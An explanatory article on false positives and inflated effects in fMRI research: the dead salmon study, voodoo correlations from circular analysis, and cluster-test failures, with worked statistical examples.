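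Many authors justified the 10-voxel rule by citing a 1995 paper by Steven Forman and colleagues. Its calculations were for two-dimensional slices, but clusters in a three-dimensional scan can also extend from one slice to the next. The salmon paper cites simulations by Vul's group in which a threshold of p < 0.005 with a 10-voxel minimum produced a "significant" cluster in pure noise almost every time.

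Miller had run into this problem himself. As a graduate student he ran an fMRI study of the difference between true and false memories, while Daniel Schacter's group ran a similar one with PET. Both found a few small active regions, in entirely different places. At a conference, Miller's team realized they needed to correct for multiple comparisons. When they did, no active regions remained, so they never published. Schacter's uncorrected results appeared in a major journal. Later studies reported yet more patterns, nearly all of them uncorrected and hard to replicate. Someone reading the journals would conclude that scans can distinguish true memories from false ones, because the failed studies weren't published.

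The blogger Neuroskeptic (2009) wrote in *fMRI Gets Slap in the Face with a Dead Fish* that only the study's colourful example was original, and that researchers had developed the corrections in the 1990s. Bennett told Live Science that he was trying to persuade the minority of researchers who still did not use them. According to the salmon paper, these researchers did not want to put their results at risk by giving up statistical power.

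### The case against strict correction

Some researchers thought the holdouts had a point. Lieberman and Cunningham (2009), in *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, replied in the same journal issue as Bennett, Wolford and Miller. They argued that steadily stricter cut-offs for avoiding false positives (Type I errors) had dramatically increased the number of missed effects (Type II errors). Strict correction also biases the field towards the senses and movement, because seeing a light or moving a hand produces a large response that survives almost any correction, while subtler responses, such as those in complex thought and emotion, tend to disappear. It also harms meta-analyses, which pool many studies, because they can't use results that nobody reported.

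*Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research* recommended a cut-off of 0.005 with a minimum of 10 voxels. In its simulations, this gave a false discovery rate similar to the actual rate in ordinary behavioural research, and raising the minimum to 20 voxels reduced it to 0.05.

Vul's group found that the 10-voxel version would produce a false cluster in pure noise almost every time, but the two results are compatible. Nearly every map can contain a false cluster while only a small share of all the reported clusters are false, provided that the maps also contain plenty of real ones. However, a fixed cut-off can't guarantee a fixed share of errors when the number of real effects is unknown. For example, if a task has no effect, every cluster is false.

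The two sides also disagreed about which kind of error is easier to correct. Lieberman and Cunningham called false positives "self-erasing" because they will not replicate. Bennett, Wolford and Miller argued that false negatives are easier to correct, because a later study can still find an effect that an earlier one missed. A false positive stays in the literature, they said, because a failed replication is hard to publish. Miller's unpublished study counts against Lieberman and Cunningham on this point. False positives get corrected through replication only if journals publish the failures, and in 2009 such papers were rare.

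Bennett and his co-authors accepted that missed effects are a real problem. They suggested that a researcher worried about power could set the false discovery rate at 0.10 or higher instead of 0.05. They would also allow an uncorrected map if it came with the corrected figures. They insisted only that readers be able to tell how common false positives were likely to be across the whole brain. Lieberman and Cunningham's side would seem to lose little by agreeing to that.

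Many researchers treated the recommendation as general permission to use uncorrected cut-offs. In *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, Yeung (2024) examined 225 papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited the article and found that 152 did so to justify a cut-off. Only 30 of these used one of the two recommended rules, and another 44 used a formal correction. The remaining 78 used some other uncorrected rule, mostly without explaining why. The simulations had assumed a particular voxel size and amount of smoothing, and none of the uncorrected papers matched the rule, voxel size and smoothing together. By then, uncorrected papers were a small minority of the field.

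### What one fish cannot show

The study won a 2012 Ig Nobel prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. Some people took it as proof that fMRI is worthless, but Scientific American rejected that reading. The corrected analysis rightly found no nerve activity in the dead fish, so the standard tools worked when the researchers used them.

The salmon scan also can't show how many published results were false, since that depends on the studies' power and the number of real effects. Thomas Nichols and Satoru Hayasaka re-examined 11 fMRI and PET studies in 2003, and three had no significant voxels left after familywise correction. On this evidence, Bennett, Wolford and Miller thought it quite likely that some published results consisted entirely of false positives. But a study of a real effect could also lose all its significant voxels after correction if its power was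 low.

The salmon study also had only one subject, as Bennett and his co-authors acknowledge, while most published maps come from groups. A fluke in one person's scan rarely recurs at the same place in everyone else's. But a group map still consists of thousands of tests, so it has the same problem with false positives. Unlike a dead fish, living people also breathe and fidget, and their head movement can follow the timing of the task and create a false response strong enough to pass any correction.

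The dead salmon was a very clean control because its true response was exactly zero in every voxel. Taylor and colleagues think an exactly zero response is unlikely anywhere in a living brain's grey matter. If they are right, few coloured voxels in a human map are false positives in the strict sense of having a true response of zero, and it would be more useful to know which responses are large enough to matter.

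The salmon scan also did not directly test the 10-voxel rule, because the team had lowered the minimum to three voxels to suit a small brain. The corrected maps showed no activity, but this does not prove that the corrections keep false positives at the stated rate. A method that wrongly found activity in half of all dead fish would still have a 50% chance of passing this test. Checking that a 5% error rate is really 5% takes many scans with no real effect.

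The corrections also address only whether an effect exists, not whether its reported size is accurate. The salmon paper warns about a separate mistake, in which researchers choose voxels because they correlate strongly with some variable and then report the strength of that correlation in the same voxels.

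## Why were the correlations between brain activity and personality too high?

Many of the best-known results in social neuroscience were correlations between activity in a brain region and another measure, usually a questionnaire score. For a 2003 paper in *Science*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people during a game that exposed them to social rejection. People who later reported more distress had shown more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, with a correlation of 0.88. In 2005 Sander and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.96 between people's proneness to anxiety and the response of a visual region to angry speech.

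A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 0 if they have no linear relationship, 1 if every point lies on a rising line, and −1 if every point lies on a falling line. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.96 means that activity in one small part of the brain accounted for 92% of the variation in anxiety. *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009) reports that correlations above 0.4 are rare in psychology and medicine.

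Vul and colleagues wanted to know why the correlations were so high. Their paper circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" and drew several rebuttals before a journal published it under a milder title in May 2009.

### The reliability ceiling

Vul's group first argued that the measurements were too noisy to produce such high correlations. Someone who fills in the same personality questionnaire twice rarely gets exactly the same score, and the same person's brain response changes from one scan to the next. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

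observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Published reliabilities for the main personality scales ran from 0.73 to 0.78, and Vul's group used 0.8 as a fairly generous figure for questionnaires. Reliabilities for fMRI varied more, ranging from 0 to 0.76 in a finger-tapping study and averaging 0.60 in a memory study. The group used 0.7 for fMRI. If the true correlation were 1, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (the paper prints 0.74). A true correlation of 1 is far-fetched, since it would mean that blood flow in one region during one task completely determined a personality trait.

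This ceiling is uncertain because it depends on estimates of reliability. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that those estimates were too low. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.9. Matthew Lieberman was also an author of the rejection study.

This limit also applies only to the expected result, and one small study can exceed it by luck. Nichols and Poline (2009) estimated in *Commentary on Vul et al.’s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* that, with 25 people, the result falls within about 0.4 of the true correlation 95% of the time, so a true 0.7 could appear as 0.9. A more exact calculation for a true correlation of 0.7 gives a range of 0.42 to 0.86 with 25 people, which just excludes 0.9, and 0.24 to 0.90 with 13 people, as in the rejection study.

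In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues agreed that any sample correlation below 1 is possible. But the articles they surveyed contained 78 correlations above 0.74. Luck was an unlikely explanation for so many high correlations, because it lowers correlations as well as raising them.

### How researchers chose the voxels

The survey covered 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and some measure of personality or emotion. The methods sections were often too brief to show how the correlations were calculated, so Vul's group emailed the researchers to ask whether the reported correlation came from one voxel or an average of several, how they had chosen the voxels, and whether they had used the same data for choosing and for measuring. Researchers replied for 53 of the articles.

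In 23 of the articles the correlation came from a single "peak" voxel, and in 30 it came from an average. Only seven of the 30 had picked their voxels purely by anatomy. For 28 of the 53 articles (53%), the researchers described this procedure:

1. At every voxel, they calculated the correlation across people between brain activity and the questionnaire score.
2. They kept the voxels where this correlation passed a cut-off.
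3. They reported the correlation in those voxels, from the same data.

Many of the correlations were too high because they came from circular analysis, which uses the same data to select a result and to measure its size. Vul's group called this the "non-independence error", and other neuroscientists call it double dipping. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses.

### Why selection inflates a correlation

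Suppose a study has 20 people and uses a cut-off of p < 0.001 at each voxel. A correlation has a t value like any other effect:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 20 people, a two-sided test at 0.001 requires a t value of 3.92, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. Every voxel that passes therefore has a measured correlation of at least about 0.68, positive or negative, whatever its true correlation.

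If the true correlation in a voxel is 0.3, fewer than one study in fifty would find it at this cut-off. Those that do are the studies in which noise happened to push the correlation up by a lot. In Yarkoni's simulations, the correlations that passed averaged 0.73, and this average hardly changed when he changed the true value. (He gives the minimum as 0.65, which is the figure for a one-sided test.) More people would lower the minimum, and with it the inflation:

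| People | Smallest r that passes at p < 0.001 | Average r among those that pass, if the true r is 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The averages are approximate, and the one for 20 people is Yarkoni's.

Reporting the peak voxel, the one with the highest measured correlation, inflates the result further. According to slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), random fluctuation would make some measured correlations higher than others even if every voxel in a region had the same true correlation.

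Vul's group also showed that the procedure can produce a high correlation from random numbers. They simulated 1,000 experiments with 10 people each, using random numbers for each person's personality score and activity in 10,000 voxels. They kept the voxels whose activity correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01. With 10 people, that requires an r of more than 0.7, and dozens of the 10,000 voxels reach that by chance. The average activity of those voxels correlated very strongly with the made-up personality score.

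Lieberman's group replied that a sample of 10 people was unrepresentative, because the surveyed studies had 18 on average, and with 18 people noise rarely produces a correlation above 0.8. Vul's group found that the studies reporting correlations that high averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16.

To show the same error outside neuroscience, Vul's group compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They averaged the correlations of only the stocks that passed a high cut-off and got −0.87. There is no reason to expect the same stocks to follow the temperature over the next ten days.

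Many of the criticised articles also printed a scatterplot, with one dot per person, to show that the correlation did not depend on one or two unusual people. This check fails after circular selection because the chosen voxels are the ones where the dots already lined up. Even the random data produced a convincing plot.

Circular selection can also create a false difference between groups. Takahashi and colleagues (2006) reported that activity in a voxel in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), while a voxel in the temporal lobe showed the reverse (0.88 in women, −0.07 in men). They had chosen the insula voxel because it correlated with jealousy in men, and the temporal voxel because it correlated with jealousy in women. Only the high correlations came from a circular analysis, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

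### Whether an effect exists

Part of the dispute in 2009 arose because some people were answering whether a brain region was related to a trait at all, while others were answering the separate question of how strong the relationship was.

Lieberman's group said that Vul's group had misdescribed the studies. In their account, researchers ran a single test, in which they calculated the correlation at every voxel, corrected for the number of voxels and reported the regions that passed. This is a valid way to find out where a relationship exists. The correlations and scatterplots they then presented only described the regions that the test had found.

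Nichols and Poline agreed with this. With a familywise error rate of 5%, few studies would report a voxel that was pure noise, so they considered the simulation with random numbers irrelevant. They compared brain maps to studies that search the whole genome for links to disease. Geneticists routinely publish plots of uncorrected p values from these studies, and their readers know not to treat the most extreme values like the result of a single planned test.

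In their reply, Vul's group largely conceded that the correlations existed. They did not object to a properly corrected search of the whole brain, and they admitted that their random-number simulations might have misled readers into thinking that the whole literature was noise. They made an exception for a group of articles, including the rejection study, that had misused a rule about cluster size.

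It is less clear how much it helps to know that a correlation exists. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, doubted that many true correlations are exactly zero, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that any response in grey matter is exactly zero. If they are right, a large enough study would find significant correlations almost everywhere, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

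Vul's group contrasted the reported correlation of 0.96 with a hypothetical true correlation of 0.1, which would account for 1% of the differences in anxiety. The size matters because a relationship that weak could have many uninteresting causes. For example, anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which affect the BOLD signal.

### How large the effect is

Every commentator accepted that circular analysis inflates correlations. According to Vul's reply, Lazar, who had helped introduce the false discovery rate to brain imaging, took this for granted. Lindquist and Gelman found Lieberman's account of the one-step test compelling but still called the reported correlations "radically inflated", because correcting for the number of tests does not change the r values of the voxels that pass.

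The two sides still disagreed about how large the inflation was and whether it had misled anyone. Lieberman's group compared the circular correlations in Vul's survey with the rest, estimated the bias at about 0.12, and called it modest. They also thought the non-circular correlations might be too low. Researchers often choose voxels that respond reliably to the task, and such voxels may vary little from person to person, which weakens any correlation with personality. The group estimated that correcting for this would raise the non-circular correlations by about 0.13, enough to close the gap.

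Vul's group tested that idea on their own sample. Voxels chosen by anatomy alone should not have this problem, so their correlations should have been higher. The two sets of correlations were about the same, and the 95% interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.06, well below 0.13.

The figure of 0.12 is a poor estimate of the bias. The non-circular correlations in the survey clustered around 0.6, but they were also a selected group, because journals mostly print significant results, and in samples this small a correlation well below 0.5 would often not have been significant. If both groups are too high, the difference between them understates the inflation. The bias also depends on the number of people in the study, the noise and the true correlation, so no single figure applies to every study.

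Researchers can measure the inflation directly by analysing the same data again without the circular step. Vul's group knew of only one such attempt, by Poldrack and Mumford in 2008, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, and the share of variation it explained fell from 66% to 31%. From this single study, nobody can say how typical the drop is.

Lieberman's group maintained that researchers had never meant the correlations as estimates of how strong the relationships were. Vul's group found passages in the articles that interpreted them that way. In 2005 Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute compared a circular correlation from the scanner with an ordinary one from a questionnaire and concluded that brain activity accounted for nearly five times as much of the variation (74% against 16%). They suggested that such methods might explain far more about personality than questionnaires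 could. A Stanford press release quoted another researcher, Ochsner, calling his correlations "insanely strong".

Lieberman's group also accused Vul's group of using data selectively. Lieberman told The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that the analysis had left out about 50 correlations, nearly all of which worked against its argument. Vul's group attributed the omissions to clerical errors and added the missing values, except for 35 from one article whose relevance it disputed. The count of 66 circular correlations among the 78 highest includes those 35.

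The reported correlations were too high even for the voxels the researchers chose. If the researchers scanned more people and measured exactly the same voxels, the correlation would usually be lower, because the luck that got those voxels selected would not recur. This is a problem for Neuroskeptic's argument in Discover's *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI* that the reported number describes the chosen voxels accurately and is misleading only if readers take it to represent a whole region such as the amygdala.

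Yarkoni agreed with Vul's group that the correlations were inflated but thought small samples were the main cause. He imagined a study that avoids circular selection by testing ten regions chosen in advance from an anatomy book, each with a true correlation of 0.4. With 20 people and a cut-off of 0.005 (to allow for ten tests), each region has only a 13% chance of being significant, and the significant correlations average 0.69. Reporting only the significant regions would therefore greatly overstate the effect, even without circular selection.

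The two explanations are compatible, since both involve reporting only the results that pass a cut-off. When the results that fail are never published, as with Miller's study of true and false memories, psychologists call this the file-drawer problem. Vul's group described circular analysis as a version of the same problem within a single study, where the unreported results come from tens of thousands of voxels. They also confirmed Yarkoni's observation that the highest correlations tended to come from the smallest studies, whether or not the analysis was circular.

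### How common was circular analysis?

Neuroscientists also made this error in analyses other than correlations with personality. For *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on its circular analysis, and some of the distortions might be small.

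They also showed that circular analysis can invalidate a significance test as well as inflate an estimate. They simulated a brain with one active region that responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to condition D. They located the region properly, by looking for voxels with more signal in A than in D and correcting for the number of tests. Then they used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. A sound test at the 0.05 level would find a false difference in about 5% of runs, but this one found a difference in 20%.

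The error came from voxels around the edge of the region. Some of them passed the selection test only because noise had raised their signal during A, and including them made A look stronger than B. So the circular test was wrong even though the region was real and the researchers had found it with a rigorous method.

Another demonstration used real scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte's group trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to tell from the scans which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgment they were making. They trained it on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half, which is normally a sound precaution, but they had already used all the runs to choose which voxels to analyze. The classifier was more than 90%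 accurate on both questions, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, the same as guessing. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer tell which judgment people were making. It could still identify the kind of object about 75% of the time, though this was lower than in the original analysis.

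Researchers can make this mistake without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of one research programme's own work, describes how people spend months alternating between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. The mistake also makes results look better, which helps them get published. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a later review of 86 imaging studies of language after a stroke, found that some studies had still chosen a region because it was active in one group and then used it to compare that group with another.

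The error is much older than fMRI. In 1950 Edward Cureton, who studied the design of psychological tests, wrote about tests built by choosing the questions that best predicted an outcome, such as graduating from college. He dismissed accuracy figures calculated from the same data used to choose the questions as "baloney," after finding that a test judged this way looked accurate even when the outcomes were random.

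### Choosing voxels without the answer

The remedy is to use separate data to choose the voxels and to measure the effect. Vul's group recommended choosing the voxels without looking at the questionnaire scores. For the rejection study, a researcher could take the part of the anterior cingulate that was more active when people were excluded than when they were included, average the activity of those voxels into one number per person, and only then calculate the correlation with distress.

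An independent localiser is a separate scan used only to find the region. It may pick out the wrong voxels, because those that respond most strongly on average are not necessarily the ones that differ most between anxious and calm people. If a region's activity rose in some people and fell in others, its average response could be zero, and a localiser would miss it.

Splitting the data avoids this problem. If each person completed four scanning runs of each condition, the researcher can use two runs of each to find the voxels that correlate with the trait and the other two to measure the correlation. This halves the data for each person, which makes each measurement noisier by a factor of about 1.4, but it does not reduce the number of people. The researcher runs only one test on the second half, so the strict correction used in a whole-brain search is unnecessary.

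However, both halves of the data come from the same volunteers. If the 13 people in a study happen to include a few anxious ones with unusually active insulas, the correlation will show up in both halves and still not hold for people in general. Poldrack and Mumford had split their data by run, so even their lower figure of 0.56 could be too high. Vul's group acknowledged in their reply that splitting by person instead of by run might be the better test.

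Leaving one subject out at a time lets researchers choose voxels without using data from the person being measured, while still using nearly the whole sample. In a study of 20 people, the researcher sets aside the first person and uses the other 19 to choose the voxels. The first person's activity in those voxels becomes their value. The researcher repeats this for each person, then correlates the 20 values with the 20 questionnaire scores. The chosen voxels vary slightly from round to round, so the result describes a method of finding a region more than it describes one fixed region.

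Lindquist and Gelman proposed instead keeping all the voxels and modelling their correlations together. Their model assumes that most correlations are small and pulls each estimate towards the average, with the noisiest estimates moving the most. This reduces the exaggeration without discarding any data. They admitted that their simple version ignored the similarity between neighbouring voxels, and that building a realistic model would be hard.

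None of these methods protects against reporting only the significant results, which is the problem in Yarkoni's example of the ten regions. He suggested that researchers either ignore the size of correlations or always report a confidence interval with them. An interval helps less than it seems to, because the usual calculation also doesn't account for this selection. If the correlation in a sample of 20 people is 0.73, the standard 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.89, which excludes the true value of 0.3 in the example above.

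Larger samples reduce the problem. Yarkoni cites two studies in which Gray and colleagues correlated a personality trait with activity in the anterior cingulate. With 14 people, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.84. With 53 people, the effect remained, but the correlation was −0.28. He calculated that a whole-brain search at p < 0.001 would need 60 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, which is large for psychology. The studies in Vul's survey averaged 18 people.

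## Why did the standard tests for clusters give too many false positives?

Because voxel-by-voxel corrections miss so many real responses, most fMRI researchers who corrected for the number of tests used a cluster test, which judges a patch of neighbouring voxels by its size. Woo, Krishnan and Wager surveyed 814 papers from 2010 and 2011 for *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (2014), and about three quarters set a threshold on cluster size. In 2016 a Swedish and British team reported the results of running cluster tests on scans of people who had not been doing any task. The tests should have given a false positive in 5% of analyses, but at some common settings they gave one in more than half.

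### Two thresholds

A cluster test first applies a lenient cut-off to each voxel, called the cluster-forming threshold. This is usually a p-value between 0.01 and 0.001, with no correction for the number of voxels. The software forms clusters from neighbouring voxels that pass. It then works out how large a cluster noise alone would produce, somewhere in the brain, in only 5% of studies, and discards every smaller cluster. This second step should hold the familywise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the map) at 5%.

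Cluster tests rely on noise being less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over the cut-off than one, as *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains. A weak response spread over a large region can pass a cluster test even if none of its voxels would survive a Bonferroni correction. However, the researcher learns only that there is a response somewhere in the cluster, which may cover several brain regions.

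SPM and FSL, two of the three main software packages, calculate the size limit with random field theory, which treats the noise in a brain map as a smooth random surface. Karl Friston and colleagues extended the theory to cluster sizes in 1994. In their approximation, the chance that noise produces at least one cluster of k voxels or more is

P = 1 − exp(−m × exp(−β × k^(2/3)))

Here m is the expected number of noise clusters in the whole brain, and β is (1.33 / s)^(2/3), where s is the average size of a noise cluster. The theory gets m and s from the volume of the brain, the smoothness of the map and the cluster-forming threshold.

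Suppose a brain has 187,500 voxels, each 2 millimetres wide, and the noise is as smooth as if someone had blurred unrelated values with a width of 8.3 millimetres. The formula then gives these approximate figures for pure noise:

| Cluster-forming threshold | Voxels that pass | Clusters | Average size (voxels) | Size needed for significance (voxels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1,875 | 90 | 21 | 320 |
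| 0.005 | 940 | 62 | 15 | 215 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 22 | 9 | 95 |

A more lenient threshold lets in more noise, which forms larger clusters, so the minimum cluster size has to be higher. If the theory underestimates how large noise clusters get, that minimum will be too low and false clusters will pass.

### What the calculation assumes

*Reply to Chen et al* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lists five approximations behind these p values. Two are that the noise follows a normal distribution and that the map is smooth compared with the size of a voxel. The other three matter especially for clusters.

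Random field theory assumes that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. For the smoothness in the example, the correlation at a distance of d millimetres would be exp(−d²/50). That is 0.61 at 5 millimetres, 0.14 at 10 and 0.01 at 15, so noise in voxels 15 millimetres apart should be almost unrelated.

The theory also assumes that the noise is equally smooth across the brain. Smoother noise forms larger clusters, so a single size limit for the whole brain is too low in regions where the noise is smoother than average.

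Finally, the formula for cluster size is accurate only when the cluster-forming threshold is high, and researchers can't tell from the formula how high it needs to be.

AFNI, the third package, replaces the formula with simulation. Its program 3dClustSim generates thousands of images of random noise, smooths them and counts how often clusters of each size appear. This avoids the need for a high threshold. However, the program smoothed its noise with a Gaussian blur of the same width everywhere, so it still relied on the first two assumptions.

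### The Forman error

Before anyone had checked these assumptions on a large scale, some researchers were making a simpler mistake with cluster thresholds. They treated the ten-voxel rule at a cut-off of 0.005 as a full correction. Vul and colleagues objected to this in the articles they criticised, including the study of social rejection. The mistake became known as the "Forman error", after the 1995 paper cited by the researchers who made it.

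In the example above, a cluster formed at a threshold of 0.005 must contain about 215 voxels, or 1,700 cubic millimetres, to be significant. Ten of those voxels occupy only 80 cubic millimetres, and even ten voxels 3 millimetres wide occupy 270.

In *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Neuroskeptic considered the Forman error "pretty much fatal" and more serious than circular analysis. A study that makes it has little protection against reporting a correlation that doesn't exist at all. At the time, he knew of only two papers that had made the error.

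A stricter version of the rule, with a first cut-off of 0.001, was much more common. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested it on scans of people who were not doing a task. With four of the five analysis programs they tried, the chance of at least one false cluster was between 50% and 90%.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

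Laboratories pooled their scans of people at rest in the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project, which made it practical to check whether a corrected test keeps its false positive rate to 5%. In 2012 Anders Eklund and others used 1,484 of these scans to test SPM on one person at a time, and found at least one false positive in up to 70% of cases. They blamed SPM's model of how noise carries over from one image to the next. It was unclear whether the problem would affect group studies, which mostly depend on differences between people.

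In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested software packages on resting scans of 499 healthy people, scanned in Beijing, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Oulu. They gave each package the scans along with the timing of a task that nobody had done, such as ten seconds of activity alternating with ten seconds of rest. Each package then cleaned and analysed the scans in its usual way.

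The team then drew 20 or 40 people at random and tested whether they responded, as a group, to the imaginary task. They also split the same number of people into two groups and tested whether the groups differed. There was no real effect to find in either case, so they counted any analysis with a significant result as a false positive.

"Cluster failure" (2016) tested four task timings, four amounts of smoothing, two group sizes, and both one-sample and two-sample tests on data from three sites, which makes 192 combinations. It ran each combination through five analysis tools with three types of threshold (a voxel test, and cluster tests with cluster-defining thresholds of p = 0.01 and p = 0.001), and repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different random groups. The total was 2.88 million analyses, which the paper rounds to 3 million. With 1,000 repeats, a test with a true false positive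 rate of 5% would usually show a measured rate between 3.65% and 6.35%.

The voxel tests had error rates mostly at or below 5%, and often well below. Cluster tests with a cluster-forming threshold of 0.01 gave false positives in 50% of analyses or more, according to Nichols, and Discover Magazine gives the highest rate as 70%. At a threshold of 0.001, the cluster tests' error rates were much lower but still nearly always above 5%.

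The threshold people used depended heavily on their software. The survey by Woo's team included 480 studies with enough detail to tell:

| | SPM | FSL | AFNI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default cluster-forming threshold | 0.001 | 0.01 | none |
| Most common choice in the survey | 0.001 (69%) | 0.01 (65%) | 0.005 (42%) |
| Default smoothing | 8 mm | 5 mm | 4 mm |
| Source of the size limit | random field theory | random field theory | simulated noise |

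AFNI's error rates were high even at 0.001, partly because of a programming error. FSL's were slightly lower than SPM's in one direct comparison, but FSL's default was the threshold that gave more false positives.

FSL's default program for group analysis, FLAME1, seemed to be an exception, since the false positive rate of its cluster tests was often under 5%. FLAME1 estimates how much people truly differ from one another, and this estimate can't be negative. Nobody was doing the imaginary task, so the true difference was zero and any error could only make the estimate too large. That made the t values too small and the test too strict. When the team instead compared random groups of people scanned while doing a real task, FLAME1 did no better than FSL's simpler method.

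### Why the voxel tests held and the cluster tests failed

When Eklund and colleagues pooled the t values from 1,000 random comparisons, the values closely matched the theoretical distribution for every program except FLAME1. A voxel test requires little more than this match, but a cluster test also requires predicting the shape and extent of noise.

*Cluster failure* attributes the false positives mainly to the assumption that similarity between voxels follows a Gaussian curve. The similarity was close to the curve at short distances, but distant voxels were more alike than the curve allows. This explains why the threshold of 0.01 did worse than 0.001. Clusters must be larger to be significant at 0.01, and the error at long distances matters more for large clusters. If the clusters in the worked example were round, the smallest significant one would be about 17 millimetres across at 0.01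 and 11 at 0.001.

Smoothness also varied across the brain. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain towards the back, where the maps were especially smooth. They appeared least often in white matter, the tissue that carries connections between regions.

The low threshold may itself have been a problem, because the formula is accurate only for high thresholds. The team could not separate the threshold's effect from that of the long tail.

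To see whether real studies had the same problem, "Cluster failure" (2016) reanalysed four public datasets in which people had done tasks such as judging rhymes or accepting gambles. It compared FSL's cluster p values with those from a permutation test. With a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01, the permutation p values for clusters of about 400 voxels were 10 to 100 times larger. With a threshold of 0.001, those for clusters of about 100 voxels were 1.25 to 10 times larger. One cluster's p value rose from 0.018 to 0.249, well above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

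### A permutation test on clusters

The permutation test for clusters works like the one for voxels, except that the software records the largest cluster in each shuffled map. In this invented example, persons 1 and 2 are patients, and persons 3 and 4 are healthy. The numbers are each person's contrast at each of six voxels in a row.

| Person | Group | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 | Voxel 6 |
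| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | patient | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | patient | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | healthy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | healthy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The first step is to subtract the healthy average from the patient average at each voxel and keep the voxels where the difference is at least 2. (Real software would use t values.) Voxels 1 to 4 pass, so the largest cluster has four voxels.

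If being a patient makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary and any two of the four people could equally well have been the patients. There are six ways to choose them. The software repeats the analysis for each and records the size of the largest cluster:

| People labelled as patients | Difference at voxels 1 to 6 | Largest cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 (the real patients) | 3, 5, 5, 4.5, −0.5, −2 | 4 |
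| 1 and 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1, −1, 1, −0.5, −1.5, 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1, 1, −1, 0.5, 1.5, −3 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0, 0, 0, −1.5, −0.5, 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −3, −5, −5, −4.5, 0.5, 2 | 1 |

Only the real labelling, one of the six, gives a cluster of four or more, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. With four people, p can never be smaller than that. Two groups of 20 allow about 138 billion labellings, so software takes a random sample of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000.

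A permutation test shuffles the group labels but leaves each person's map unchanged, so the shuffled data keep any similarity between distant voxels and any variation in smoothness. Recording only the largest cluster from each shuffle corrects for testing many clusters. The test assumes only that people are interchangeable between the groups if the groups don't differ.

A study with a single group has no group labels to shuffle. Instead, the software repeatedly picks some people at random, flips the sign of every value in their maps (3 becomes −3), and records the largest cluster. This is valid if the noise is symmetric, so that a deviation of 3 is as likely as one of −3.

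In the 2016 analyses, the permutation test had the correct error rate in every two-group comparison, for both voxels and clusters, at both thresholds. It was less reliable in tests of a single group.

Nichols had co-written a guide to permutation tests for brain researchers in 2002, but the tests used to be slow. The 2015 version of the study needed 384,000 tests of 1,000 shuffles each, which took about 15 days on one computer with a powerful graphics card. The team estimated that FSL's permutation program would have taken 10 to 30 years. An ordinary desktop computer can now run a permutation test for a single study in less than a minute.

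### The bug and the 40,000 studies

*False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected some of the headlines that followed. *Wired* had "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question", and ScienceAlert wrote that a bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research. Both treated two separate findings as one.

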